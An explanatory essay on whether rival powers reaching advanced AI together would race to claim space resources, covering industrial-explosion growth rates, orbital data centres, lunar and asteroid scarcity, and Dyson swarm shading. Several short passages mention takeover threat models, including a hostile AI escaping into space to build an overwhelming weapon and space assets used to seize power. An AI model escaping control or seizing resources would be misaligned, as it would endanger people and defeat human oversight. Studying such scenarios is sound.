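# Would a multipolar transition to advanced AI set off a race to claim space?

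## The claim and the terms it uses

A cosmic land grab is a rush to take control of matter, energy or positions in space before others do. Nobody has carried one out, and a large one is impossible with present rockets. Several writers on the long-term effects of AI think a large one could become possible soon after AI systems take over most of the world's research and production. Some also think a rush becomes more likely if two or more rival powers reach that stage together.

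Suppose two states have about equally good AI systems, and next year either could send self-replicating machinery (equipment that builds copies of itself from local material and energy) to the asteroids. After twenty doublings, one such factory would become about a million. Both states would be willing to leave the asteroids alone for fifty years while diplomats work out who should get what, but neither knows what the other intends. Each has to consider that if it waits and the other doesn't, it may never catch up. A state that prepares a launch only as a precaution also looks the same as one that wants to claim the asteroids first, so its rival has a reason to prepare a launch too.

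### Transitions with one winner and with several

The *transition to advanced AI* is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the research and production that people do now. It may include an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research, with each generation finding better algorithms for the next. This process can also slow down. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of digital researchers that double the performance of their successors, which then manage only a 1.5-fold gain. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to yield at least a doubling of output, many times in a row. Judging from past efficiency gains in software, they put the chance of that at roughly even.

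A transition is *unipolar* if a single state, firm, coalition or AI system ends up with far more power than all others together, and *multipolar* if two or more independent actors keep comparable power. Both terms describe the outcome, so a transition can look multipolar for years and then become unipolar if one side gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) treats superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a plausible source of such a lead, if only because superintelligent labour would quickly make up more than 99% of the economy.

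In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, which he says include the allocation of territory. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. A singleton is different from a unipolar transition, because equal rivals could found a singleton by treaty, and the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could decline to found one.

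Bostrom adds that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. So if powers spread across the solar system first and merged their governments on Earth afterwards, they would still lack a common authority over what they had taken, unless the colonies joined too.

### What makes it a land grab

In a land grab, actors hurry because whatever one takes, the others can't have. Plenty of activity in space doesn't shut others out in this way. The Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions collected material from asteroids to study it, and neither made the next mission's job any harder. People who want a town on Mars for its own sake can build it next to somebody else's. A race for prestige is also a race, but the prize is to be seen arriving first, and the winner can then go home, as the Americans did after the Moon landings.

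A rough test is to imagine that every actor is guaranteed its fair share, however late it comes, and that everybody believes the guarantee. Actors hurrying only to secure resources would slow down, while rivals for prestige would hurry as much as before.

Real programmes mix these motives. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says competition in space between the United States and China is sharpest at the Moon's south pole, where many expect to find water ice. Getting there first can bring scientific prestige, operational advantage and influence over who later gets access and resources. Only the last of these is clearly a land-grab motive. So states' hurry to reach the Moon shows that they can move quickly, but it is weak evidence that they would rush to claim the asteroids.

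A land grab also needs no fighting, and it doesn't strictly need a race, since one actor could do it alone. The Forethought paper describes a nation or company that comes to dominate everyone else by claiming unowned resources in space, without military action and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. That would make the land grab awkward to resist, and by the time the imbalance became alarming, it might be too late to do much about it.

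### Where the worry comes from

The idea of a race to claim space is older than present AI. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave as they spread from star to star without coordination. He assumed that whoever lands first at a star gets it, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, and that colonists differ enough in their values for selection to act on them. Under these assumptions, colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain eventually occupy the frontier.

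Hanson models selection over a long migration. His model doesn't include AI or rival governments monitoring each other's launches, and one of its results fits poorly with a rush to leave. In two cases that Hanson could solve, colonists do best to launch only after growth at home has slowed. This suggested to him that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would stay in our solar system until economic growth stopped speeding up.

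Bostrom used Hanson's paper as a point in favour of a singleton, or at least of a good singleton. He listed "a future space colonization race that would burn up our cosmic commons" among the things a singleton could prevent, and described Hanson's model as predicting that outcome where no singleton exists. This slightly overstates the model, because Hanson assumes that property rights go unenforced rather than deriving it from the lack of a single authority. If several powers respected and policed one another's claims, there would be no singleton, but Hanson's model would not apply.

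MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly changed the date at which such a race might happen. Their Forethought paper lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring within years, alongside new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. They draw a parallel with Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with fifty times the territory by 1900, partly because of better military technology. Russia still draws much of its power from that land. The parallel is loose, since people already lived on the land Russia took, but it shows how a temporary lead can give a country lasting control of territory.

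*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes contests for Earth, the solar system and the galaxy, each of which begins only if nobody has won the one before. In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, announced a podcast in which Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to keep rivals out of space. They also discuss how such a lead might shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race ever happens. A credible threat to claim the solar system could give a country bargaining power well before anyone acts on it.

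### The argument in five premises

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI makes expansion off Earth fast and cheap.
2. Early claims bring large and lasting gains.
3. The actors want those gains.
4. Several actors are close enough in ability for each to fear the others.
5. They cannot bind themselves to wait.

If all five hold, each actor expects that a rival will claim whatever it leaves unclaimed, so each moves as early as it can. They would race even if they all preferred a slow, orderly division and none of them was malicious or mistaken.

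The five premises strongly support the conclusion but don't guarantee it, because an actor that fears a rival's launch has options besides a launch of its own. It can threaten to strike the launch site, or to jam or hack whatever reaches orbit. If such threats are believable, these premises could lead to a standoff or a war instead of a race.

The case for fast expansion starts with the pace of research. The Forethought paper estimated in March 2025 that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, against 4% a year for human researchers. On its simple model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort. The paper assumes 10,000-fold instead, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Its conservative scenario, which has no feedback loop in software, still gives a ten-million-fold rise in the decade after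 AI matches human researchers, 1,000 times the assumed requirement. But the paper also predicts the smallest speed-ups in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and building machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid looks very much like one of those fields. The argument also depends on an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and factories without human labour. If the industrial explosion takes many decades, rivals may still compete for space, but they can watch one another and bargain while the stakes are small.

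Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so anyone who could use the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined. A supply that large could leave enough for latecomers, who might also copy the pioneer's designs and avoid its failures. A rush therefore makes sense only if an early claim deprives others of something they can't replace or gives its holder the means to dominate them. Otherwise, countries and companies would probably expand at whatever pace was profitable, without worrying much about going second.

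Whether a race starts depends partly on how much the actors want space resources. The later Forethought essay, on sharing the benefits of superintelligence, argues that the United States would do better with a guaranteed four-fifths of an enormous gain than with an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Leaders who reason that way would give up a lot of asteroids for a guaranteed share. But unclaimed resources reward whoever is most willing to grab them, and one such actor may be enough to set the others moving. Fear could also drive a race. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* imagines a hostile AI that escapes into space and builds an overwhelming weapon from the material there, while the defenders stay on Earth. It concludes that defenders should mobilise at least enough resources to beat whatever an attacker could build.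 By that reasoning, even a government with no other interest in asteroids needs some. A general lack of ambition would therefore prevent a race only if everyone with the means shared it and knew that the others did too.

If one actor is far ahead, there is no race, but that actor may still claim as much of space as it likes at its own pace. The chance of this happening depends partly on the argument's other premises, which weakens the argument as a whole. The more easily a small lead grows into dominance, the less time several actors are likely to stay evenly matched. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagree about whether one actor would pull ahead. One guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that an economy with accelerating growth would give someone a decisive strategic advantage before going to space matters. Another agrees that a one-year head start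 would be decisive, but concludes that no such gap will open because every faction with the technology will start growing as fast as it can. A close race would reach the asteroids only if the second commenter is right.

The remaining premise is that rivals cannot make binding promises. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main agreement on the use of space, leaves unclear which private uses of resources it forbids. AI might make firmer commitments possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine nations that build verifiable limits into their automated militaries, or that hand enforcement to "treaty bots" which both sides can inspect. If such devices work before the first large launch, rivals could divide the solar system or postpone the decision, and the other four premises would no longer be enough for a race.

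The Forethought essay offers reasons for hope even without new technology. It compares many agreements of this sort, including agreements to leave space resources unclaimed for now, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Repetition helps because a player who cheats in one round loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. But this only works if the cheated side can still retaliate, and it may not be able to if an early claim brings a lasting and decisive gain.

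## How AI could make industry in space grow fast

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that AI makes expansion off Earth fast and cheap, is about factories on Earth. People who expect a fast expansion think AI will let industry multiply on Earth first, and that similar machines will later multiply in space. Their case for growth on Earth draws on economic data, and they mostly extrapolate from it to space.

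### From directed workers to factories that build factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how the growth might begin with AI directing human workers. A factory worker could wear a phone with a camera and microphone, letting an AI system follow the work and suggest improvements. Forethought guesses that this would make workers about twice as productive, and that better planning would make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as desk workers switch to physical jobs. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold. This gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how productive human workers can be.

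Robots then gradually replace the human workers, until they can do everything that goes into making more robots, from mining to final assembly. A network of factories does the copying, with each one making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Once robots can do all the work, the number of human workers no longer limits output, and growth compounds. Very small machines might take over in a last stage, because small things can generally build copies of themselves faster than large things.

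Forethought expects all this to start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly. Once a company has trained a good AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but it would still need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

### How long a doubling takes

The *doubling time* is how long a stock of machinery or output takes to double. For robots it is still fairly long. Forethought puts the latest doubling of the world's robots at six years, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that yearly robot production doubles about every three years.

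Forethought estimates the doubling time of factories that copy themselves in two ways. One is based on how quickly a factory pays for itself. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used. If all that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Abundant AI labour could make the same equipment more productive, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

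The other estimate is based on a single robot. If it works day and night and does the work of six American labourers earning $40,000 a year each, it produces $240,000 a year. If it costs about $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. That is too optimistic, because today's robot prices depend on factories that already exist, and building new ones within weeks would be extremely expensive. After correcting for this, Forethought again estimates about a year, though it trusts this method less. Overall, it gives a looser estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

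Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed version of the factory calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). He used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

A simple example is an economy with only one product, which serves as both machine and material. Suppose each machine makes one unit a year, of which 0.41 is used for materials and to replace worn-out machines, and the other 0.59 becomes new machines. With continuous compounding, the number of machines doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.2 years. Binder's calculation extends this to all the industries together. It finds the mix in which every industry can grow at the same rate without running out of inputs, and calculates that rate.

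He estimates a growth rate of 0.59 a year if factories run at the pace of a national emergency, and 0.95 if they never stop, which means a doubling every nine months. Both figures allow for construction delays and poorer ores. Owners would also consume some of the output instead of reinvesting it, which lengthens the doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years in one standard model of saving.

Forethought and Binder didn't reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement shouldn't be treated as confirmation. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the factory method, and both compare American output with American capital.

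A bigger uncertainty is whether full automation will happen at all. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that some human labour will stay necessary. That seems right, but it also means his tables can't show whether full automation will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

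Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a partial answer. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, because everyone who lost other work could move to that task. This assumes that they can learn the task and get to where it's done, and they can't get to an asteroid.

Growth also wouldn't start at full speed. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few machine tools, and rearranging it would take years. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. It expects that ceiling to rise, but new factories take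 time to build.

Later doublings could be quicker, because producers learn from experience. Across the economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production, according to research that Forethought cites. If robots follow the same pattern and the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, so if this pattern continued indefinitely, production would grow without limit within six years. Some physical limit must therefore end the acceleration.

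Forethought bases that limit on biology. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and one of rats in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest doubling time robots could achieve. This is weak evidence about factories. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, also by Binder, points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, as an industrial economy must.

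Binder instead estimates growth from energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. He designs a power system that takes as little energy to build as he can manage, with plastic film panels that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last a year. Including the factories, the delays and 1,000 kilometres of power lines with storage, he calculates that the system could double in about sixteen days. His other designs could double in between ten days and a month.

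That speed limit is for energy production alone. Binder says robots and chips could slow the rest of the economy because their supply chains are much longer. One battery catalyst in the design also needs to last a year, but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. So doublings every year or two have decent support if full automation comes, but the only support for doublings every few weeks is that known physics seems to allow them.

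### When Earth gets crowded

Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with such panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 18, so use could grow by a factor of 330, or between eight and nine doublings, before Earth ran out of land. Once growth reached full speed, that would take less than a decade at one doubling a year, or about seventeen years at one every two years.

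These dates don't depend much on the details. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, allows 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres for 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centres. At that density, the same land would yield only a quarter to a half as much power, so growth would reach the limit one or two doublings earlier. Some materials would run short sooner. Binder's panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium.

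Waste heat also limits how much energy people can use on Earth. Nuclear power and power beamed down from orbit add heat to the planet, whereas solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so an extra 1,200 terawatts would add 1%. Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it would have to warm by about 0.25%, or 0.7°C, to radiate the extra heat, leaving out feedbacks such as melting ice. Six doublings of present energy use would bring the world to about this level, and every further doubling would double the warming.

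In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani focus on this limit to try to mediate between natural scientists who see hard limits to growth and economists who expect substitutes. Importing energy from space wouldn't help, because using it on Earth would still produce heat. To grow much beyond this point, industry would have to operate off Earth.

Political opposition would probably limit industrial growth on Earth before physical limits did. Few people want solar panels on all the farmland and forests, and many already object to much smaller projects. According to a count cited by Parrack and Moorhouse, local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of American data-centre projects by mid-2025. Binder thinks restrictions mostly move construction elsewhere, to neighbouring states if one American state bans the robots, or to China if the United States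 does. By the same reasoning, enough restrictions on Earth would make space attractive. A satellite operator deals with a small number of federal agencies, while a company building a data centre on the ground has to satisfy local authorities as well.

These numbers help test the earlier guess that Earth has so much room for growth that somebody would become dominant before space mattered. Eight doublings are a 256-fold increase, which leaves plenty of time for one side to get far ahead. If industry had to fill Earth before expanding into space, the guess would probably be right.

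But a firm will put machines in orbit as soon as that is cheaper than putting them on Earth, even if most of the Sahara is still empty. A country might also go to space early because it is losing the contest on the ground. An actor in a hurry, though, would probably burn gas on Earth before it hauled solar panels into orbit. In Binder's tables, an economy that runs on today's mix of fuels can double in about seven months, compared with seventeen for one that runs on present-day solar panels.

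### What has flown and what companies have announced

The most developed commercial plans for industry in space are for orbital data centres, which are solar-powered satellites full of AI chips. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in almost constant sun and collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

By May 2026 very little of this had flown. Starcloud, a start-up, had launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, had twelve satellites in operation and had run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit. SpaceX's Starship, the rocket most of the larger plans depend on, had flown eleven times. SpaceX had caught and reflown a booster, the lower half of the rocket, but had not yet caught or reused the upper half, which goes to orbit.

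Companies have announced much larger projects. Google plans tight clusters of satellites that carry its own AI chips. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin has plans too. Elon Musk has said space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

Whether that is plausible depends mostly on launch costs. Parrack and Moorhouse put the present cost at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. To supply one kilowatt around the clock from orbit takes about 17.6 kilograms of panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, at a hardware cost of about $1,200. The cheapest off-grid alternative they consider on the ground, solar panels with gas as a backup, costs about $5,600. So orbit wins if launching 17.6 kilograms costs less than the difference of $4,400, which works out at $250 per kilogram. They expect Starship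 to get below that if SpaceX learns to reuse it:

| Launch cost per kilogram | What Starship would need | What that would make competitive |
|---|---|---|
| About $230 | A reusable booster, with a new upper stage each time | Solar power in orbit, against off-grid power on the ground |
| About $90 | Ten flights for each booster and upper stage | Whole data centres in orbit |
| About $50 | Twenty-five flights for each | Solar power in orbit, against any present source on the ground |

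Moving computing to orbit would save only a modest amount, even if launches cost $50 per kilogram and engineers could make the servers half as heavy. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a gigawatt of computing would then cost about $30 billion over five years, compared with at least $37 billion on the ground. The chips account for over $25 billion in both cases. Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, so at a failure rate of 9% a year, a satellite fleet would lose 38% of its computing power in five years.

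Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that orbital data centres are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, though they find it credible that most new capacity could go to space during the 2030s. In their slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts in orbit during 2031, compared with around 100 gigawatts of new data centres forecast on the ground by 2030. In their fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. American regulators currently allow Starship 145 launches a year, enough to put perhaps half a gigawatt in orbit. The forecast assumes that no transformative AI arrives, so it describes the starting point for an industrial explosion but gives little indication of its speed.

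Consultancies expect data centres in orbit at similar dates but disagree about the economics. Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* forecasts that growth will begin in the early 2030s. BCG thinks they could be technically feasible at scale within five to ten years but are unlikely to compete on cost, and it puts today's premium at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on the ground. Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* forecasts that early demand will come from governments, armed forces and other customers willing to pay extra. This disagreement has limited bearing on a land grab, because even 100 gigawatts is only about half a per cent of the power the world uses now, and every satellite would still come from a factory on Earth.

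### Building from local material

A fleet that comes entirely from Earth grows only as fast as people can build and launch it. The land-grab argument depends on explosive growth, which would require machines to mine and refine material in space and build more machines from it. Probes have brought asteroid samples to Earth, but nobody has refined asteroid ore in space, let alone made a mining robot from it. Binder's fast-growing economy relies on about 400 industries that supply one another. An asteroid factory would need either its own versions of those industries or shipments from Earth.

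The quick designs for Earth can't be used in space unchanged. About half the energy needed to make Binder's solar film goes into plastics, which industry makes from oil and gas. His batteries use air for oxygen and cooling. But a solar collector in open space needs no battery for the night and doesn't have to survive wind and rain, so it might be lighter than his.

Getting rid of heat is harder without air, especially at low temperatures. A radiator in Earth orbit sheds about 630 watts per square metre at 20°C and about 3,200 at 150°C, according to Parrack and Moorhouse. So a furnace can use a fairly small radiator, while computer chips, which have to stay cool, need a large one.

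Even if a factory in space could make almost everything on site, the parts it had to import could still limit its growth. Suppose a 1,000-tonne factory gets 99% of what it needs from an asteroid and imports the last 1%, mostly electronics. After twenty doublings it would weigh about a billion tonnes and would have needed 10 million tonnes of imports. Lifting those imports just to low Earth orbit would take nearly 70,000 Starship launches, half of them during the final doubling. Well before then, rockets and chip plants on Earth would limit how fast the factory could grow.

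Chips may be a problem on Earth too. A commenter on part 1 of Binder's series argues that the chip industry could be the main bottleneck because it is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy can make up for the delays by expanding the chip industry more. This reply is reasonable for Earth, where the industry already exists. But on an asteroid, a chip plant would probably be one of the last things to work, and until it did, every new robot would have to wait for chips to be delivered.

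Finally, developing the machines requires trial and error. The OSIRIS-REx mission needed seven years to bring a sample back from an asteroid. If an asteroid refinery took three rounds of trial and error at that pace, development would take 21 years, about as long as twenty yearly doublings. AI systems could shorten this by testing many designs at once, and some tests could happen in vacuum chambers or on the Moon, which is only a few days away. But the Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity and a small asteroid has almost none, so a machine that can dig and sort rock on the Moon might still fail on an asteroid.

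## What there is to claim in the solar system

The first contest would be in the solar system, even though Forethought points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside it. The next star is more than four light years away, so even a very fast probe would need decades to get there, and a country trying to outgrow a rival can't wait that long. Launching probes to other stars also takes a great deal of energy, and the Sun is the obvious source.

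### Energy and mass

The International Astronomical Union (IAU 2015) sets the standard value for the Sun's output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance receives 1,361 watts, and NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* gives Earth's diameter as 12,756 kilometres, so Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. It reflects roughly 30% of that back into space. The *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (Energy Institute 2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts.

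| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Binder's solar panels on all of Earth's land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | about 300 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |

Once panels had filled Earth's land, the Sun's output would still allow about 36 more doublings of energy use.

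The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar argument in the 1960s, on a much slower timetable. As Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* restates it, a civilisation that grows by 1% a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years, and has to look beyond its planet long before then. A trillion times present human energy use is about 5% of the Sun's output. At one doubling a year, which some forecasts give for a fully automated economy, the same growth would take forty years.

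To collect that much energy, an actor would need a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star. Each collector keeps to its own orbit, whereas a solid shell would drift and could hit the Sun. A swarm can also start small, with the first collectors powering the factories that make the next ones.

The material for a swarm could come from Mercury, the Moon or the asteroid belt. If collectors weigh 100 grams per square metre, as Binder's plastic film does, enough to surround the Sun at Earth's distance would weigh about 2.8 × 10²² kilograms. At Mercury's average distance, where the sphere is much smaller, they would weigh about 4.2 × 10²¹ kilograms. The table below takes Mercury's mass from ESA's *Meet Mercury*, the Moon's from NASA and the asteroid belt's from a common estimate. It counts every kilogram as usable, which is optimistic.

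| Body | Mass in kilograms | Full swarms at Earth's distance | Full swarms at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 12 | 78 |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 2.6 | 17 |
| Asteroid belt | about 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Jordan Stone, who wrote the Forum post on three stages of competition, expects a builder in a hurry to start with asteroids, and says they contain more than enough material. By these numbers, they contain more than enough for a whole swarm only if the collectors are lighter than Binder's film or orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury. A thousandth of a swarm would use only about 1% of the belt, even at Earth's distance from the Sun.

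Asteroids also have the advantage of weak gravity. A load has to reach 4.3 kilometres a second to leave Mercury and about 2.4 to leave the Moon, while a gentle push is enough on a small asteroid. Jupiter has more mass than all the other planets combined, but its escape velocity is nearly 60 kilometres a second, so nobody would start there.

### Orbits and radio frequencies

These totals are little help in judging whether anyone needs to hurry. That depends on whether one actor's use of something leaves less of it for others or keeps them out altogether.

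Satellites already limit one another's use of orbits around Earth to some extent. Satellites at the same height can cross each other's paths at several kilometres a second, so operators have to leave gaps between them. Two satellites that transmit on the same frequency to the same place interfere with each other. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) groups orbits and the radio spectrum with Antarctica and the deep seabed as resources over which no single nation has generally recognised jurisdiction.

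One project can affect a whole band of orbits. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes how MIT researchers in 1958 considered surrounding Earth with a ring of 480 million copper antennas to improve military communications. They made two experimental launches before better communications satellites made the ring unnecessary. *Megastructures* describes today's satellite constellations as the very early stages of a mini Dyson swarm.

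The energy available in Earth orbit is small compared with the Sun's output. A solid disc of panels reaching all the way to geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would collect roughly 44 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than six doublings. Orbits near Earth matter more for their other uses. *AI takeover using space assets* notes that critical infrastructure depends increasingly on space systems, though it's unclear which of them would most help somebody trying to seize power. An actor that crowded its rivals out of low orbit could therefore gain influence on Earth long before it collected much energy.

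### Scarcity on the Moon

The Moon provides the best evidence that scarcity can come early. Elvis and colleagues expect the missions of the 2020s to converge on a handful of small sites, even though the Moon's surface covers 38 million square kilometres and almost all of it is free for anyone to use. There are typically fewer than ten important sites of each type, and each is only a few kilometres across.

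The Peaks of Eternal Light, near the Moon's poles, are the clearest case. The Moon's axis is tilted by only 1.5 degrees, so from a high enough point at a pole the Sun circles the horizon and hardly ever sets. A base there would get almost continuous solar power and avoid most of the 300-degree temperature swing between day and night at a typical site on the equator. Together the peaks cover only a few square kilometres. Because the Sun is always low, a tall tower of solar panels could cast a shadow long enough to cut off solar power to a base some distance away.

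The craters below the peaks have been dark for up to 3.5 billion years, and some of these cold traps contain ice. One estimate puts the water at a billion tonnes. That is enough to fuel over a million Space Shuttle launches, but Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, holds about 35 times as much. The ice is patchy, with signs of it on the surface in only 3.5% of the cold traps. The coldest spots, about a kilometre across, would suit infrared telescopes, which need to stay cold, but nearby mining would cover the mirrors in dust.

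An operator can keep others away from a site without claiming it. When Elvis and colleagues wrote, a lander could miss its target by a few hundred metres, so a new arrival had to aim well clear of anything already there. NASA recommended a distance of at least two kilometres. Better navigation can reduce that distance, but a landing rocket also throws up rocks and dust, and heavier landers throw up more. Apollo 12 blew away several tonnes of soil, and some of the finest dust escaped the Moon.

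A latecomer could land farther away and send a rover. The first arrival might then surround the best ground with a ring of solar panels connected by cables on poles. Officially this would be a power system, but a rover couldn't get through without damaging it. Elvis and colleagues suggest that the rival might respond with a legged rover that steps over the cables, and that such measures could lead to an arms race.

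Better technology would ease some of this scarcity. In the Moon's weak gravity, solar towers a kilometre high may be feasible, and they would reach sunlight from many more places. Better maps could reveal either more or less scarcity. When a spacecraft mapped thorium at three times the earlier resolution, the rich deposits turned out to be more concentrated than they had looked.

A polar site also wouldn't let anyone outgrow the rest of the world. A wall of panels a kilometre high and a kilometre wide would face about 1.4 gigawatts of sunlight, less than a ten-thousandth of humanity's current energy use. The site would be more valuable as a place to make fuel and test machines for use further out. So crowding at the poles could start quarrels within a few missions, but it's a poor guide to how hard anyone would fight for the asteroids.

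### Asteroids and the orbits near the Sun

Astronomers know of tens of thousands of asteroids that pass near Earth. If a company mines one, a rival can pick another, though it may be harder to reach or contain less metal. But the first company to reach an asteroid could probably keep everyone else off it. Most near-Earth asteroids are less than a kilometre wide, so a safety zone as large as the one NASA recommended for the Moon would cover the whole asteroid.

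Mining can also affect people who have no stake in the ore. In another post, Stone describes how mining could change an asteroid's orbit, for instance by removing mass or throwing off debris that pushes the asteroid the other way. Most near-Earth asteroids are in fairly stable orbits, and a change could eventually put one on course for Earth.

A 1,000-tonne factory that could copy itself would need about 51 doublings to turn the whole asteroid belt into factories. After 44 doublings, the factories would have used less than 1% of the belt. If they doubled every year, the rest would be gone seven years later, so rivals who waited for signs of scarcity would get very little warning.

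Orbits close to the Sun are valuable because sunlight is stronger there, so a builder can collect more energy with the same amount of material. According to ESA, sunlight at Mercury varies between 6,272 and 14,448 watts per square metre over the planet's orbit, roughly five to eleven times the level at Earth.

Heat limits how close to the Sun a structure can be. A thin black sheet that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides would settle at about 60°C at Earth's distance and about 260°C at Mercury's average distance. At a tenth of Earth's distance it would reach about 770°C, more than enough to melt aluminium. Mirrors would stay cooler because they reflect most of the light.

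Stone points out that collectors nearer the Sun can also shade those behind them. If a rival builds a swarm inside yours, you can get the lost light back only by building even closer in. He expects this to set off a race towards the Sun, which would end when the collectors melted or became too expensive to cool. The actor with the best design might then win everything, so Stone doubts that several owners could share the Sun for long.

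Shading would be slight at first. A swarm that catches 0.1% of the Sun's light, spread evenly in all directions, takes only 0.1% from everyone further out. But an actor could position its collectors to shade a particular rival. If the rival had a thin ring of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, a ring about 850,000 kilometres tall at Mercury's distance, in the same plane, would block all of its sunlight. This inner ring would cover only about 0.7% of the sky as seen from the Sun. The rival could respond by spreading its collectors over many planes, which would force the attacker to cover far more of the sky.

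A swarm in these orbits could also shade Earth. If it were evenly spread and intercepted 1% of the Sun's light, it would eventually cool the planet by roughly 1.5 to 2°C, counting feedbacks such as spreading ice, unless its owner left a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Everyone, including governments with no plans for space, would therefore have a reason to care who builds near the Sun.

### Stone's three contests

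In Stone's model, actors compete first for Earth, then for the Sun, and then for the galaxy. An actor could win Earth through superintelligent AI or mastery of self-replicating machines, and the Sun by controlling a Dyson swarm. They compete for the galaxy only if several powers still share the Sun. Stone guesses that the contest for Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, with a negligible share left for the galaxy.

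These are one person's rough judgements. If the contest for Earth leaves 30% open and the contest for the Sun settles nearly all of that 30%, then somebody almost always wins the Sun when nobody has won Earth. Stone's arguments are more tentative. He says only that some features of the contest for the Sun make him think one actor could dominate, and that the outcome is hard to predict because the contest will probably happen after superintelligence. But he also thinks competition for the galaxy would nearly rule out a single lasting winner, so he may mean the weights to cover only futures that somebody does manage to lock in.

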